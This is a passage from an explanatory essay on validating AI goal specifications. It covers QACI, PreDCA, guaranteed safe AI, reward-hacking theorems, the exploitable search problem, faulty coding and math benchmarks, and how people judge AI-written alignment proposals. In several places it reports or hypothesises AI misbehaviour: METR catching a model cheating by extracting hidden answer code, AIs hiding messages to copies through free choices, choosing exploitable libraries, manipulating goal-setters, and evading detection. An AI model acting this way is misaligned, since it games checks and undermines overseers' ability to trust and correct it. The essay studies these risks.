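Leake and Persson turn this story into a formula in several steps:

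- The formula covers every universe that a universal quantum computer could generate, and gives simpler universes more weight.
- Within each universe, it considers pairs of programs that might locate the question file. One program splits a complete description of the world into the file and everything else. The other puts the two back together, and can insert a different file of the same length. Simpler and faster programs get more weight.
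- The formula replaces the random data with a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length.
- It then follows the altered universe forward until an answer file appears. A special string, or signature, distinguishes genuine answers from other data.
- The answer is itself a piece of mathematics that gives a score to each action the AI could take. The formula combines the scores from all the candidate universes and locations according to their weights, and the AI looks for the action with the best total.

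The person's answer can include further queries, so they can pass notes to themselves in another version of the same interval, and from there to the next. A chain of short intervals could add up to a very long period of reflection, so the person doesn't have to solve ethics in one sitting.

The file has to be large because a short one would turn up by accident. A program could find the four bits 1011 almost anywhere, such as in the positions of four grains of sand. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. Each has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of reading out a given random file of a million bits from unrelated data, so the chance that any of them does is below 1 in 2⁹⁹⁸⁹⁹⁹.

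Copies are a more serious problem. If the formula located a backup of the file instead of the original, changing the backup would not affect what the person read. Worse, somebody in the distant future could create many copies of the file, each followed by an answer that suited them. Leake and Persson therefore have the formula favour the matching moments closest in time, and altered worlds that share as much of their past as possible with the real one. The question must also come before a second block of data, recorded shortly before the AI is launched. The signature must take more computation than the AI can perform, so that the AI cannot forge answers.

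Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details, but have not proved that these safeguards work. They also leave open whether to combine the scores by simple averaging or by a bargaining rule that would reduce the incentive to make threats.

Kosoy's PreDCA ("Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance") identifies the person an AI should serve by looking at who caused the AI to exist. A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by behaving differently. The AI would narrow the precursors down to its likely users, infer their goals and help to achieve them. A goal is more likely to be a person's own if it is simple and few random ways of behaving would achieve it as well as the person's behaviour does. If one in 1,024 would do as well, for instance, the person scores log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, for that goal. The definition refers to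 users as they were before the AI existed, so the AI gains nothing by changing what they want. One critic suggested that the method might credit everyone with the useless goal of "acting exactly as this brain acts", which everyone achieves perfectly. That goal takes a very long description, but a lifetime of actions might contain enough evidence to outweigh the penalty for its length.

### An AI with unlimited computing power

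Orthogonal, the research group where Leake and Persson worked on QACI, proposes a test for formal goals. A goal passes if a mathematical oracle that can calculate anything, however long it would take, would act desirably when given that goal. Designing an AI with limited computing power that pursues the goal well enough is a separate task.

Validating a formal goal like U is a mathematical question that doesn't depend on any particular machine. If developers train a model to be helpful, "helpful" in practice means whatever the network has come to represent by it, and that meaning may shift when the model learns more or designs a successor. U is the same number whichever system is trying to maximise it. If maximising U leads to good outcomes, that holds for every system that maximises it perfectly, including systems nobody has thought of yet. People could therefore examine the goal years in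 advance, without access to any company's models.

One critic replied that an AI's understanding of mathematics could drift just as its other concepts can. That might happen, but it would be a failure of conformance, because the goal would still mean the same thing and the AI would no longer be pursuing it.

But nobody can run the test, because there is no such oracle. Engineers who specify a bus arbiter can have a synthesis tool build it and see what they forgot, whereas people who write a formal goal have to work out by argument alone what a perfect maximiser would do. Mathematics can determine only what the goal refers to, so people still have to judge whether that is desirable. They can therefore check the goal before the system is built, but this may not take less effort than checking the system.

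QACI doesn't fully separate the goal from the machine either. The blocks of data in its formula are likely to include the AI's own code, so the finished formula won't exist until shortly before launch, and earlier checks can cover only the template. QACI also requires that the AI be unable to compute the signature, which is hard to reconcile with a test based on a hypothetical AI with no limits on what it can compute.

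### Can a limited AI use the definition?

A common objection to QACI is that no AI could carry out the enormous calculation it specifies. *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) replies that the AI doesn't need to. On this view, a superintelligent AI will understand human values anyway, as part of its knowledge of the world, and the formula only has to point to them. The AI would notice that the calculation points to what people want, and could then work that out by easier means. If the formula pointed to something else, the AI would notice and pursue that instead.

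One can know a lot about a quantity without calculating it. Nobody will ever count the primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, but the prime number theorem shows that about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime.

In the 2012 discussion, however, a critic showed that this kind of reasoning can fail. Suppose the definition of U contains only a hash of the brain scans, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover them. The definition now begins with an exhaustive search for the scans that match the fingerprint. If only one set of scans matches, U is the same number as before. We could still say torture would probably lower U, because we know U comes from a human brain. But an AI that had only the definition and couldn't break the hash would know nothing about the person whose reflection determines U.

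This example also shows a gap in Orthogonal's test. An unlimited oracle would act identically under both definitions, so the test passes or fails both, even though a real AI may be able to use only one. Checking a goal therefore also requires checking whether a limited system can work out enough about it, which depends on the system.

The reply in the discussion was that the AI could learn from people's understanding of one another, or simply ask them. The critic answered that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and doubted that it could form one with its initial computing power. The critic also didn't see what the AI could ask or how people could answer, since nobody knows how to define a word like "torture" formally. Today's language models weaken these objections, because they already answer everyday questions about what people want. But the AI would still have to connect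 that knowledge to the formula, and the hash shows that a correct definition can leave no way to do so.

An AI might also do damage before it understood its goal. While unsure what U rewarded, it could conclude that more computers and more power would help. One participant in 2012 feared that it might consume the world's resources just to work out its goal. Another thought that an AI clever enough to take over the world for the sake of U could do so without destroying anything, and was more worried that it would never manage to do anything.

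Orthogonal accepts that a formal goal guarantees good behaviour only above some level of ability, and that developers would have to make sure their AI was past that level at launch. Its researchers also changed QACI to score actions instead of whole worlds. They hope that a weaker system would then choose something modest, such as written advice that people can read and evaluate. That would help if the system could already tell good advice from bad by the formula's standard, but it is unclear whether a weaker system could.

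### Could the AI influence the person who defines its goal?

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a different worry about Christiano's proposal. The AI's decisions affect what the people inside the definition see when they simulate the AI, so it might behave in whatever way would lead them to settle on a goal that is easy to achieve. Dai at first thought this objection applied to indirect normativity in general, whatever the hypothetical person was supposed to output.

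One reply was that an AI has no influence over people who don't listen to it. The process inside the definition should take no input from outside, and the people there should avoid running this AI or any other dangerous program.

This works while they are still thinking, but in Christiano's version they cannot ignore the AI forever, because if U didn't depend on what the AI does, the AI would have nothing to aim for. Christiano seems to have intended them to let the AI in once they had become capable enough to do so safely. Unlike real developers, they could take as long as they wanted to prepare. But they would still have to judge a powerful AI without being manipulated by it, and nobody outside could correct them if they let it in too soon.

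### Does the answer depend on the prior?

Christiano's proposal and QACI both need a prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. The usual choice is a universal prior, which gives a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ to a hypothesis that takes k bits to write down. The number of bits depends on the language. If it takes 100 bits to translate between two languages, a hypothesis's weight can differ between them by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

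For most predictions this matters little, because evidence soon outweighs the difference. But if an AI would observe the same things in the original world and in a perfect simulation run by somebody else, evidence can't favour either possibility, and only the prior determines how much weight the AI gives each. In QACI, that could determine whose answers the AI obeys.

One participant in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* conceded that this part of the proposal is "sketchy". They hoped that a properly formulated decision theory would avoid the problem, and added that researchers will have to face it anyway if it doesn't. Somebody else suggested letting the person inside the definition choose the prior. That may help later, but the AI first needs some prior to work out what the person would choose. Another participant doubted that probabilities are the right tool at all.

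### Why Christiano changed the definition

Christiano later reformulated the proposal as part of his work on getting AI systems to report what they know. His main reason was that an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried that people in such an unfamiliar setting might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

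In the newer version, everybody lives in the real world or in a future that could realistically follow from it. If a woman today cannot judge which of two plans is better, she can leave the decision to someone in a possible future, such as herself after another month of thought in a world where the AI has kept her safe. That person can delegate the decision again, and the judgment at the end of the chain determines the utility. To follow the chain, the AI has to predict ordinary people and possible futures, which it would need to do anyway to plan.

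A critic objected that the chain could lead to very unlikely futures, which an AI has little reason to be good at predicting, and that the people at the end of the chain would be busy with their own lives. Christiano answered that these people should be as similar as possible to people who will really exist, and that each should only have to say what they want for their own future.

Christiano acknowledged a problem with this idea. A wiser person in one of these futures may realise that something in her past was a mistake. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different path and she will never exist, so she may prefer to keep quiet. For this reason, he doesn't think the strongest form of the idea can work, though he believes many other ways of defining values have worse versions of the same problem.

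### What has become of formal goals

As of 2026, none of these proposals seems to have produced a formula that its author would give to a powerful AI. Coherent extrapolated volition is still a description in ordinary language. Christiano used his revised definition mainly to find out what kinds of questions an AI would have to answer honestly. Leake and Persson's account appears to be the most complete version of QACI, but *The formal goal is a pointer*, which defends the approach, says it still has many problems.

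Kosoy now mostly publishes papers and lectures on the mathematics of learning, which she regards as groundwork for alignment. She has also moved on to another scheme, computational superimitation, and hopes that a superintelligent AI will one day be based on it or something developed from it. Before that, she wants to reduce the theory's assumptions to a simple core, connect them to what other sciences know, and test them on small models with tools for inspecting what the models are doing.

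Kosoy would support a global moratorium on AI development that applied to her own group. Without one, she doesn't promise to wait until academics agree that her theory is right, because she expects other projects to build an unaligned superintelligence first. So even if a goal can be checked in advance, the people checking it may have to stop before they are sure.

### Narrower specifications

Guaranteed safe AI, the approach David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also separates the specification from the system, and adds a world model and a verifier. But its specifications can be limited to what a system must not do in a particular setting, so they don't have to capture everything people value.

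Suppose an AI controls a power grid, and the specification is that the frequency must never be more than 3 units from its target. In the world model, the controller halves the deviation every second, and changes in demand then add or subtract up to 1 unit. The AI supplies a certificate, here the claim that the deviation never exceeds 2. The verifier confirms that this is true at the start, then checks that if the deviation is at most 2, it will be at most 1 + 1 = 2 a second later. The grid therefore meets the specification at all times. Proof-carrying code uses the same reasoning to handle loops.

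People who disagree about ethics can still agree that the grid should not fail, but they also have to describe the grid correctly. If a power station shuts down and pushes the frequency by 3 units, the deviation can reach 4, and the proof doesn't cover this because the world model left out shutdowns. QACI's formula covers a vast range of possible universes, and the AI has to work out which one it is in. In guaranteed safe AI, people can inspect the world model, but only for systems that somebody is able to model.

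The main attempt to put this approach into practice is a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, gives an example of a specification that deals with uncertainty by limiting the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. For systems controlled by neural networks, Ammann hopes that AI will find certificates that people could never write by hand but a small, trusted program can check.

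Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools to help them spot unusual cases and hidden assumptions. It also supports research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. Even a narrow specification depends on somebody's values, since someone has to choose a number for the limit on the probability of harm.

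ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with the aim of building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. It has since scaled back its aims for controlling AI and expanded its aims for tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for it because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities soon. His successor, Ammann, reports that £18 million set aside for training models went to verification tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

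The programme is due to end in late 2027 and focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet.

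## Does a specification that looks right stay right under strong optimisation?

The power-grid specification limits only how far the frequency may stray from its target, so a controller could meet it by cutting off a hospital whenever demand rises. This gap does no harm if the controller can only adjust a few generators. The same specification can cause harm if the controller can also disconnect customers, because cutting demand may be the easiest way to steady the frequency.

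So far, validation has meant comparing a specification with what its designers want, without considering what kind of system will pursue it. But most specifications that people know how to write are proxies, scores that capture only part of what the designers want. Whether a proxy is good enough may depend on what the optimiser can do and how far it optimises the proxy.

### Leaving something out

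*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot a score that covers only some of the things the person values. In one example, a system ranks content for users. Ad revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to, so the designers leave well-being out of the score.

Their example has four attributes, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose neither value can fall below 0, and users' limited attention limits the sum of their squares to 100. The designers care about the sum of the two values, but the optimiser raises only one of them, revenue.

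| Stage | Ad revenue (the score) | Well-being (left out) | Total value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Middle | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Late | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first, a small loss of well-being brings a large gain in revenue, so the total rises along with the score. Later, the loss outweighs the gain and the total falls, but the optimiser continues because the score doesn't include well-being. Designers who tested the system only in its early stages would have concluded that the score worked.

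Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the score, so the state would not be final.

They point out that this alone need not be bad, since the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem shows that thoroughly optimising any incomplete score can leave the person worse off by any amount if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each further gain is worth less or takes more resources. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

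The theorem holds whatever algorithm the robot uses, as long as it keeps raising the score as far as possible. People can therefore sometimes reject a specification before any optimiser exists. Approving one is harder, because raising a score can help at first but do damage if the system keeps going.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, and both put conditions on the robot. Under one, the robot would hold every attribute the specification omits at its current level, so that any gain in the score would be a real gain. But it would then have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

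The person could instead revise the score at regular intervals. If the robot is the worst possible one, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the person could react. The person can count on some improvement if the robot never wastes resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond, and doesn't interfere with their corrections. In the example, the person would stop the robot when both values reached about 7.1. Nobody can tell from the score whether a robot will meet those three conditions.

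### Which policies can the optimiser reach?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for proxies that are safe no matter how the optimiser searches. They call a proxy unhackable if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another with a higher average proxy score never lowers the average true score.

In the paper's main example, a robot cleans a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. A plan can then score higher on the proxy only by cleaning more of the counted rooms. This adds at least one point of true value, and neglecting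 the kitchen loses at most one, so the true value cannot fall.

Suppose the robot may also choose at random. One policy cleans only the attic. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic one day in ten.

| Policy | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen, and attic one day in ten | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score and lowers the true score, so the proxy is now hackable, even though neither the proxy nor the owner's values have changed.

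Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true score does, or one of the two scores is the same for every policy. Their result applies to environments with finitely many situations and actions, when all policies are allowed, including those that involve chance.

A policy's average score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, where later actions may count for less. We can therefore picture policies as points on a map and each score as a flat, tilted surface above it. If the two surfaces slope in even slightly different directions, some small step on the map raises one score and lowers the other. Because a small step is enough, the result still holds if the robot considers only policies that are close to the best, or only those that involve very little randomness.

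If the robot has only a finite list of policies, the points on the map are separate, and there may be no policy where the bad step would lead. Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy then always exists, provided the policies differ in behaviour. They prove this by gradually tilting the true score until two policies that used to score differently score the same. A robot that never chooses by chance has such a list. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired score is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, one chosen using that score and one used for reference.

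By this definition, a proxy's validity depends on which policies the optimiser can reach, which is a fact about the system. Comparing the proxy with the owner's true values is therefore not enough to tell whether the proxy is valid. The exception is a goal that ranks every policy exactly as the owner would, which is roughly what researchers hope to define through QACI or indirect normativity.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a good definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from scores unrelated to the true one, and should specify how low the true score must fall before the result counts as hacking.

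Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing score as hackable because a robot could solve climate change instead of washing the dishes, which would do great good but score badly. Training a robot on that score is very unlikely to produce such behaviour, and failing to produce it does no harm. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, and wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid the problem with some care.

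So the theorem doesn't show that every incomplete specification is dangerous. With a less strict definition, the check would still depend on the system. Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring how likely an optimiser is to find the harmful policies, but that would require knowing even more about the optimiser.

### Does anyone need a score that withstands a strong optimiser?

Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned scores to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment. Turner also argues, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, that a score should be a training tool and not a statement of what people want.

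Turner criticises the division of alignment into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding a score whose optimisation would make a system desirable. Inner alignment means training a system that actually optimises that score. Turner uses "robust grading" for a score that stays good when a system optimises it.

Turner argues that a system trained to care about a grader's verdict will look for mistakes in the grader. Suppose a grader rates plans for making diamonds from 0 to 10. One plan in a thousand deserves a 9 and gets it, and none deserves a 10. But one plan in a million is harmful and gets a 10 by mistake. Someone who considers a hundred random plans has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a harmful one. A system that considers a billion will find about a thousand of them, and will choose one because they outrank every good plan. He is 95% confident that any such score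 will have errors like this, because there are so many possible plans and a superintelligent system would be searching them.

Turner's argument that robust grading is harder than alignment itself starts from very simple goals. Researchers don't know how to write a safe score for making diamonds, or even for duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else. If the main obstacle were the complexity of human values, these goals should be much easier. He infers that most of the difficulty comes from asking for a score that a powerful optimiser cannot exploit. Nobody has built an optimiser strong enough to test such a score, so the evidence is largely thought experiments.

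Turner also thinks robust grading is unnecessary. In training, a reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. Rewarding a robot for putting away trash makes it more inclined to do so, without necessarily making it care about the reward. Turner compares the score to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. He points out that people are the only known example of general intelligence with human-compatible values, and they acquired those values without learning to pursue a perfect internal score.

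Christiano uses the division more cautiously than this criticism might suggest. In an interview that Turner quotes, he says it applies best to one particular two-step strategy and that he doesn't think people can generally sort the parts of a system into "outer" and "inner". The first step of that strategy needs a score that captures what people want "well enough to be getting on with", although ideally the score would be exact. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, keeps the two terms and uses them to ask what kind of model would be desirable from a planned training run and why the training would produce it. Turner accepts that the division has some uses and says he is not criticising every version of it equally.

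Those who want to keep a grader can also try to improve it along with the systems it grades, for example through the debate protocols described earlier. The grader only has to withstand the systems it is grading at the time. Turner doubts this for much the same reason as Wentworth, which is that evaluating a plan is not easier than producing one if the producer knows how the grader works and is trying to fool it.

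Another option is to optimise less. Skalse and colleagues mention quantilisers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans instead of taking the best one. In the diamond example, choosing from the top thousandth would give about a 0.1% chance of a harmful plan, compared with near certainty for the system that takes the best of a billion. This protection works only if harmful plans are rare in the population being sampled, and a 0.1% chance may still be too high when the harm is irreversible.

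If Turner is right, designers can stop looking for a perfect score. But they still have to check whether the trained system cares about diamonds or about something that merely coincided with them in training, and they can't do that until the system is finished.

### When many answers pass

Even an unhackable proxy leaves some behaviour unspecified. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom gets full marks under the two-room proxy whether or not it cleans the kitchen, so if it had some other reason to leave the kitchen dirty, it could do so without lowering its score.

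UK AISI calls this kind of difficulty the exploitable search problem, after work that Pfau and Irving published in 2025. People often give AI systems tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a program or advising on research. An AI with its own agenda could pick whichever acceptable answer suits it. For example, it might always choose a software library that it knows how to break into later.

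A system's choice among equally good answers can also carry information. If a task has eight such answers, the choice can convey three bits. Over a thousand such tasks, that is 3,000 bits, enough to hide a 375-character message for another copy of the system. A reviewer who checked each answer separately would find nothing wrong. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict in debate can likewise leave the debaters free to choose among acceptable arguments.

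A more detailed specification would leave the AI fewer choices, but for research advice nobody can list everything that matters. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the AI settle the remaining choices at random. One idea is to accept only answers whose hash (a fingerprint of the answer) begins with k zeros, as about one in 2ᵏ would. But an AI could keep rewording its comments until the answer qualified, without changing the harmful part. Also, if the free choices amounted to thousands of bits, k would have to be in the thousands, and no computer could find a qualifying answer.

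Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test for something that might be wrong with an answer.
2. Alice submits an answer without seeing the test.
3. If her answer passes, she wins.
4. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good answer that passes.

If Alice always used the same library, Bob could test for that library and write an equally good program without it, so she does better by varying her choice. With unlimited computing power, and a score that only separates good answers from bad, she ends up choosing uniformly among all the good answers. If every harmful answer has a harmless counterpart that scores about as well, then at least half of her answers will be harmless.

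A critic replied that this still permits harm up to half the time, and saw no way to bring that rate close to zero. The proposal's defenders hope only that random flaws will rarely add up to a coordinated plan. The critic would rather penalise the AI for departing from what a competent person would have written. That requires a lot of human work and may hold the AI back on tasks where it is better than people.

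UK AISI lists proving that a system makes no use of its free choices as an open problem. A harmless system and a scheming one could both satisfy the same specification perfectly, so the proof would have to be about the system itself.

### Faulty scorers in practice

Benchmarks offer some empirical evidence. Each one defines success, usually with a set of automatic tests, and strong AI systems have now tried to meet many of these specifications.

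SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a bug in a real program and uses hidden tests to check whether the model has fixed it. To build the benchmark, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. That is about 82 problems, so at least about one in six problems in the benchmark is faulty.

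In one problem, the tests require a function with a particular name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the model guesses the name. In another, the description covers one fault but the tests check for three. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review backed by human judgment found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and that a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. By then, the best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

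Experts also missed errors when they wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems with definite answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that a May 2026 review using AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

These audits show that careful people can approve a narrow, testable specification and miss many faults. They don't provide an error rate for specifications of values. The coding benchmarks took many of their tests from old software projects, where programmers had written them for other purposes. A team drafting a specification for a powerful AI would presumably take more care, but it would lack some of the auditors' advantages, such as a reference solution.

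The faults that OpenAI describes in SWE-bench Verified mostly cause tests to reject correct work, which makes a model look weaker than it is. Tests that accept bad work are more worrying for safety. In 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

OpenAI began its first audit after progress on the benchmark had slowed, to find out whether the models or the problems were the cause. Its reviewers could learn from many failed attempts, which people checking a specification before any system exists would not have. But OpenAI also says that AI models now make faults easier to find, because they can inspect instructions and tests in much greater depth than was practical before. That should help with early validation too, at least for faults that a reader could recognise.

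A scorer can also become less reliable when a different model takes the test. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

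| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also notes that prompts and instruction wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger optimiser. Still, the choice of scoring rule changed the estimate more than twentyfold because this model cheated so often.

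METR could classify the attempts because it knew what counted as solving each task. For a question about values, people may disagree about whether an unexpected answer exploits the specification or reveals something they had overlooked. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. It says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't usually get when testing a model before release.

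## Can people judge alignment proposals they could not have produced?

Unlike METR, which knew what success looked like on its tasks, people judging a proposal for aligning a very powerful AI may not know what success looks like, especially if another AI wrote the proposal. For example, an AI that understands alignment better than any living person might write a forty-page proposal with a goal, a training method and an argument that the result will be safe, and someone would have to decide whether to use it.

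A proof can't settle that decision alone, because people still have to judge whether, for example, a formal definition of "harm" matches what they mean by the word.

### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who wants to train AI systems to do alignment research, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that evaluating something is easier than producing it in many fields. He says it is easier to see who is winning a match than to play well, and easier to choose a smartphone than to build one. He concedes that cryptography has exceptions, since encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. But he thinks the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

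Leike doesn't expect people to manage without help. In his main example, one language model writes a large program and another points out possible bugs for people to confirm, much as Christiano suggested for security flaws. Leike sorts tasks into levels on this basis:

- **Level one** contains tasks that people can evaluate reliably by themselves.
- **Level two** contains tasks that they can evaluate with an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks.
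- **Level three** requires an assistant trained on level-two tasks, and so on upwards.

Level two would already include all alignment research whose flaws people could confirm once someone pointed them out, but not obfuscated arguments, because nobody can locate their flaws.

The higher levels depend on assistants whose work people can't check directly, and Leike says it is hard to know when to trust them. An assistant might also recognise which tasks its supervisors can't judge and behave well only on the tasks they can.

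He proposes a randomised trial to test whether an AI assistant helps people find flaws in answers. Researchers take a real answer and make a second version with a subtle flaw. Each evaluator sees only one version, with or without the assistant, and tries to find any flaw. Because the researchers added the flaw themselves, they know the right answer even for tasks that are hard to judge. An audience member objected that evaluators might notice signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself.

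Leike and his colleagues had already run an early study of this kind, in which people looked for flaws in summaries of texts. People found more flaws when they had critiques written by a model, whether the summary came from an AI, a person, or a person who had deliberately planted a flaw. Leike described the effect as fairly subtle. The study also provides little evidence about work beyond people's abilities, because anyone with enough time can compare a summary with its text.

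### Are people too easily convinced?

Leike has also argued that if alignment proposals are no easier to evaluate than to generate, people are in trouble even when humans write the proposals, because somebody who thought of a good one would struggle to convince anyone else that it was worth using.

Wei Dai expects the opposite problem, that people will be too easy to convince, because they readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. He cites the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. He thinks formalising an argument is very difficult and doesn't help much, because people would still depend on an informal argument that the formal terms correspond to the ideas they care about.

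Suppose a proposal defines manipulation as sending a message that changes a person's stated goals. Someone could prove that the AI never sends such a message. But the AI could still steer people by choosing which facts they see, so that they act differently while stating the same goals. To notice this gap, someone has to think about what manipulation is, and checking the proof doesn't help with that.

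Dai adds that even people who have learned to distrust convincing arguments need to know when to stop looking for flaws and switch the system on.

Christiano disagrees about cryptography, and thinks it is clearly easier to recognise a good encryption system than to design one. He also thinks it is easier to recognise a good formalism than to invent one, even though people often make mistakes at both. Dai replies that this leaves out the effort people spent learning to recognise a good encryption system, for instance by discovering the kinds of attack it has to withstand. He guesses that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth of that effort, and nobody has proved that AES is secure.

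These two views are compatible. Most of the effort in judging encryption systems goes into learning which attacks to try. Once a field knows that, judging one more system takes little work. Alignment researchers are still learning how proposals fail, so they can't yet count on being able to judge a new one that easily.

### How often is persuasive work bad?

One argument for pessimism is that, of all the documents of a given length that would convince a reviewer, only a tiny fraction may be right. A participant in the discussion with Dai and Christiano suggested, purely as an illustration, that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A promising proposal picked at random would then have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of working. The participant guessed that five years of scrutiny by a leading researcher might cut the number of convincing proposals to 2¹⁵⁰, which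 would still leave about a million billion for every one that works.

Christiano answers that this argument applies equally to human authors. It implies that almost everything persuasive a person writes about alignment is bad, which he considers "kind of true and kind of not true". Authors don't choose at random from all convincing documents. He thinks the answer depends on the kind of work and the length of the evaluation. If the review is short, fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work. But if reviewers take their time and equally well-informed critics look for flaws, he expects good work to soon become easier than deception.

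Reviewers of human work also rely on some knowledge of the author. A colleague's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but the colleague probably didn't choose it for its power to deceive. If developers train an AI to win reviewers' approval, they select for convincing proposals, so the reviewers need some other reason to think those proposals are right.

Leike thinks it unlikely that unaided people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals. He is more optimistic about people with AI assistance, and points out that they can reject many good proposals without much harm, since an AI can always produce more, but accepting a bad one is much worse.

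Reviewers have to be very strict when good proposals are rare. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is good, and reviewers accept half of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 2,000 proposals, they accept on average one good one and about 20 bad ones, so only about one accepted proposal in 21 is good. Asking the AI for more proposals doesn't improve this ratio. To improve it, the reviewers have to accept a smaller share of the bad proposals, or the AI has to produce a larger share of good ones.

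### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematicians now regularly receive AI-generated results that they could not have produced themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI shared attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company released 722 manuscripts on 6 October that reported progress on 372 problems. This was far more than experts could quickly review. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

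Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

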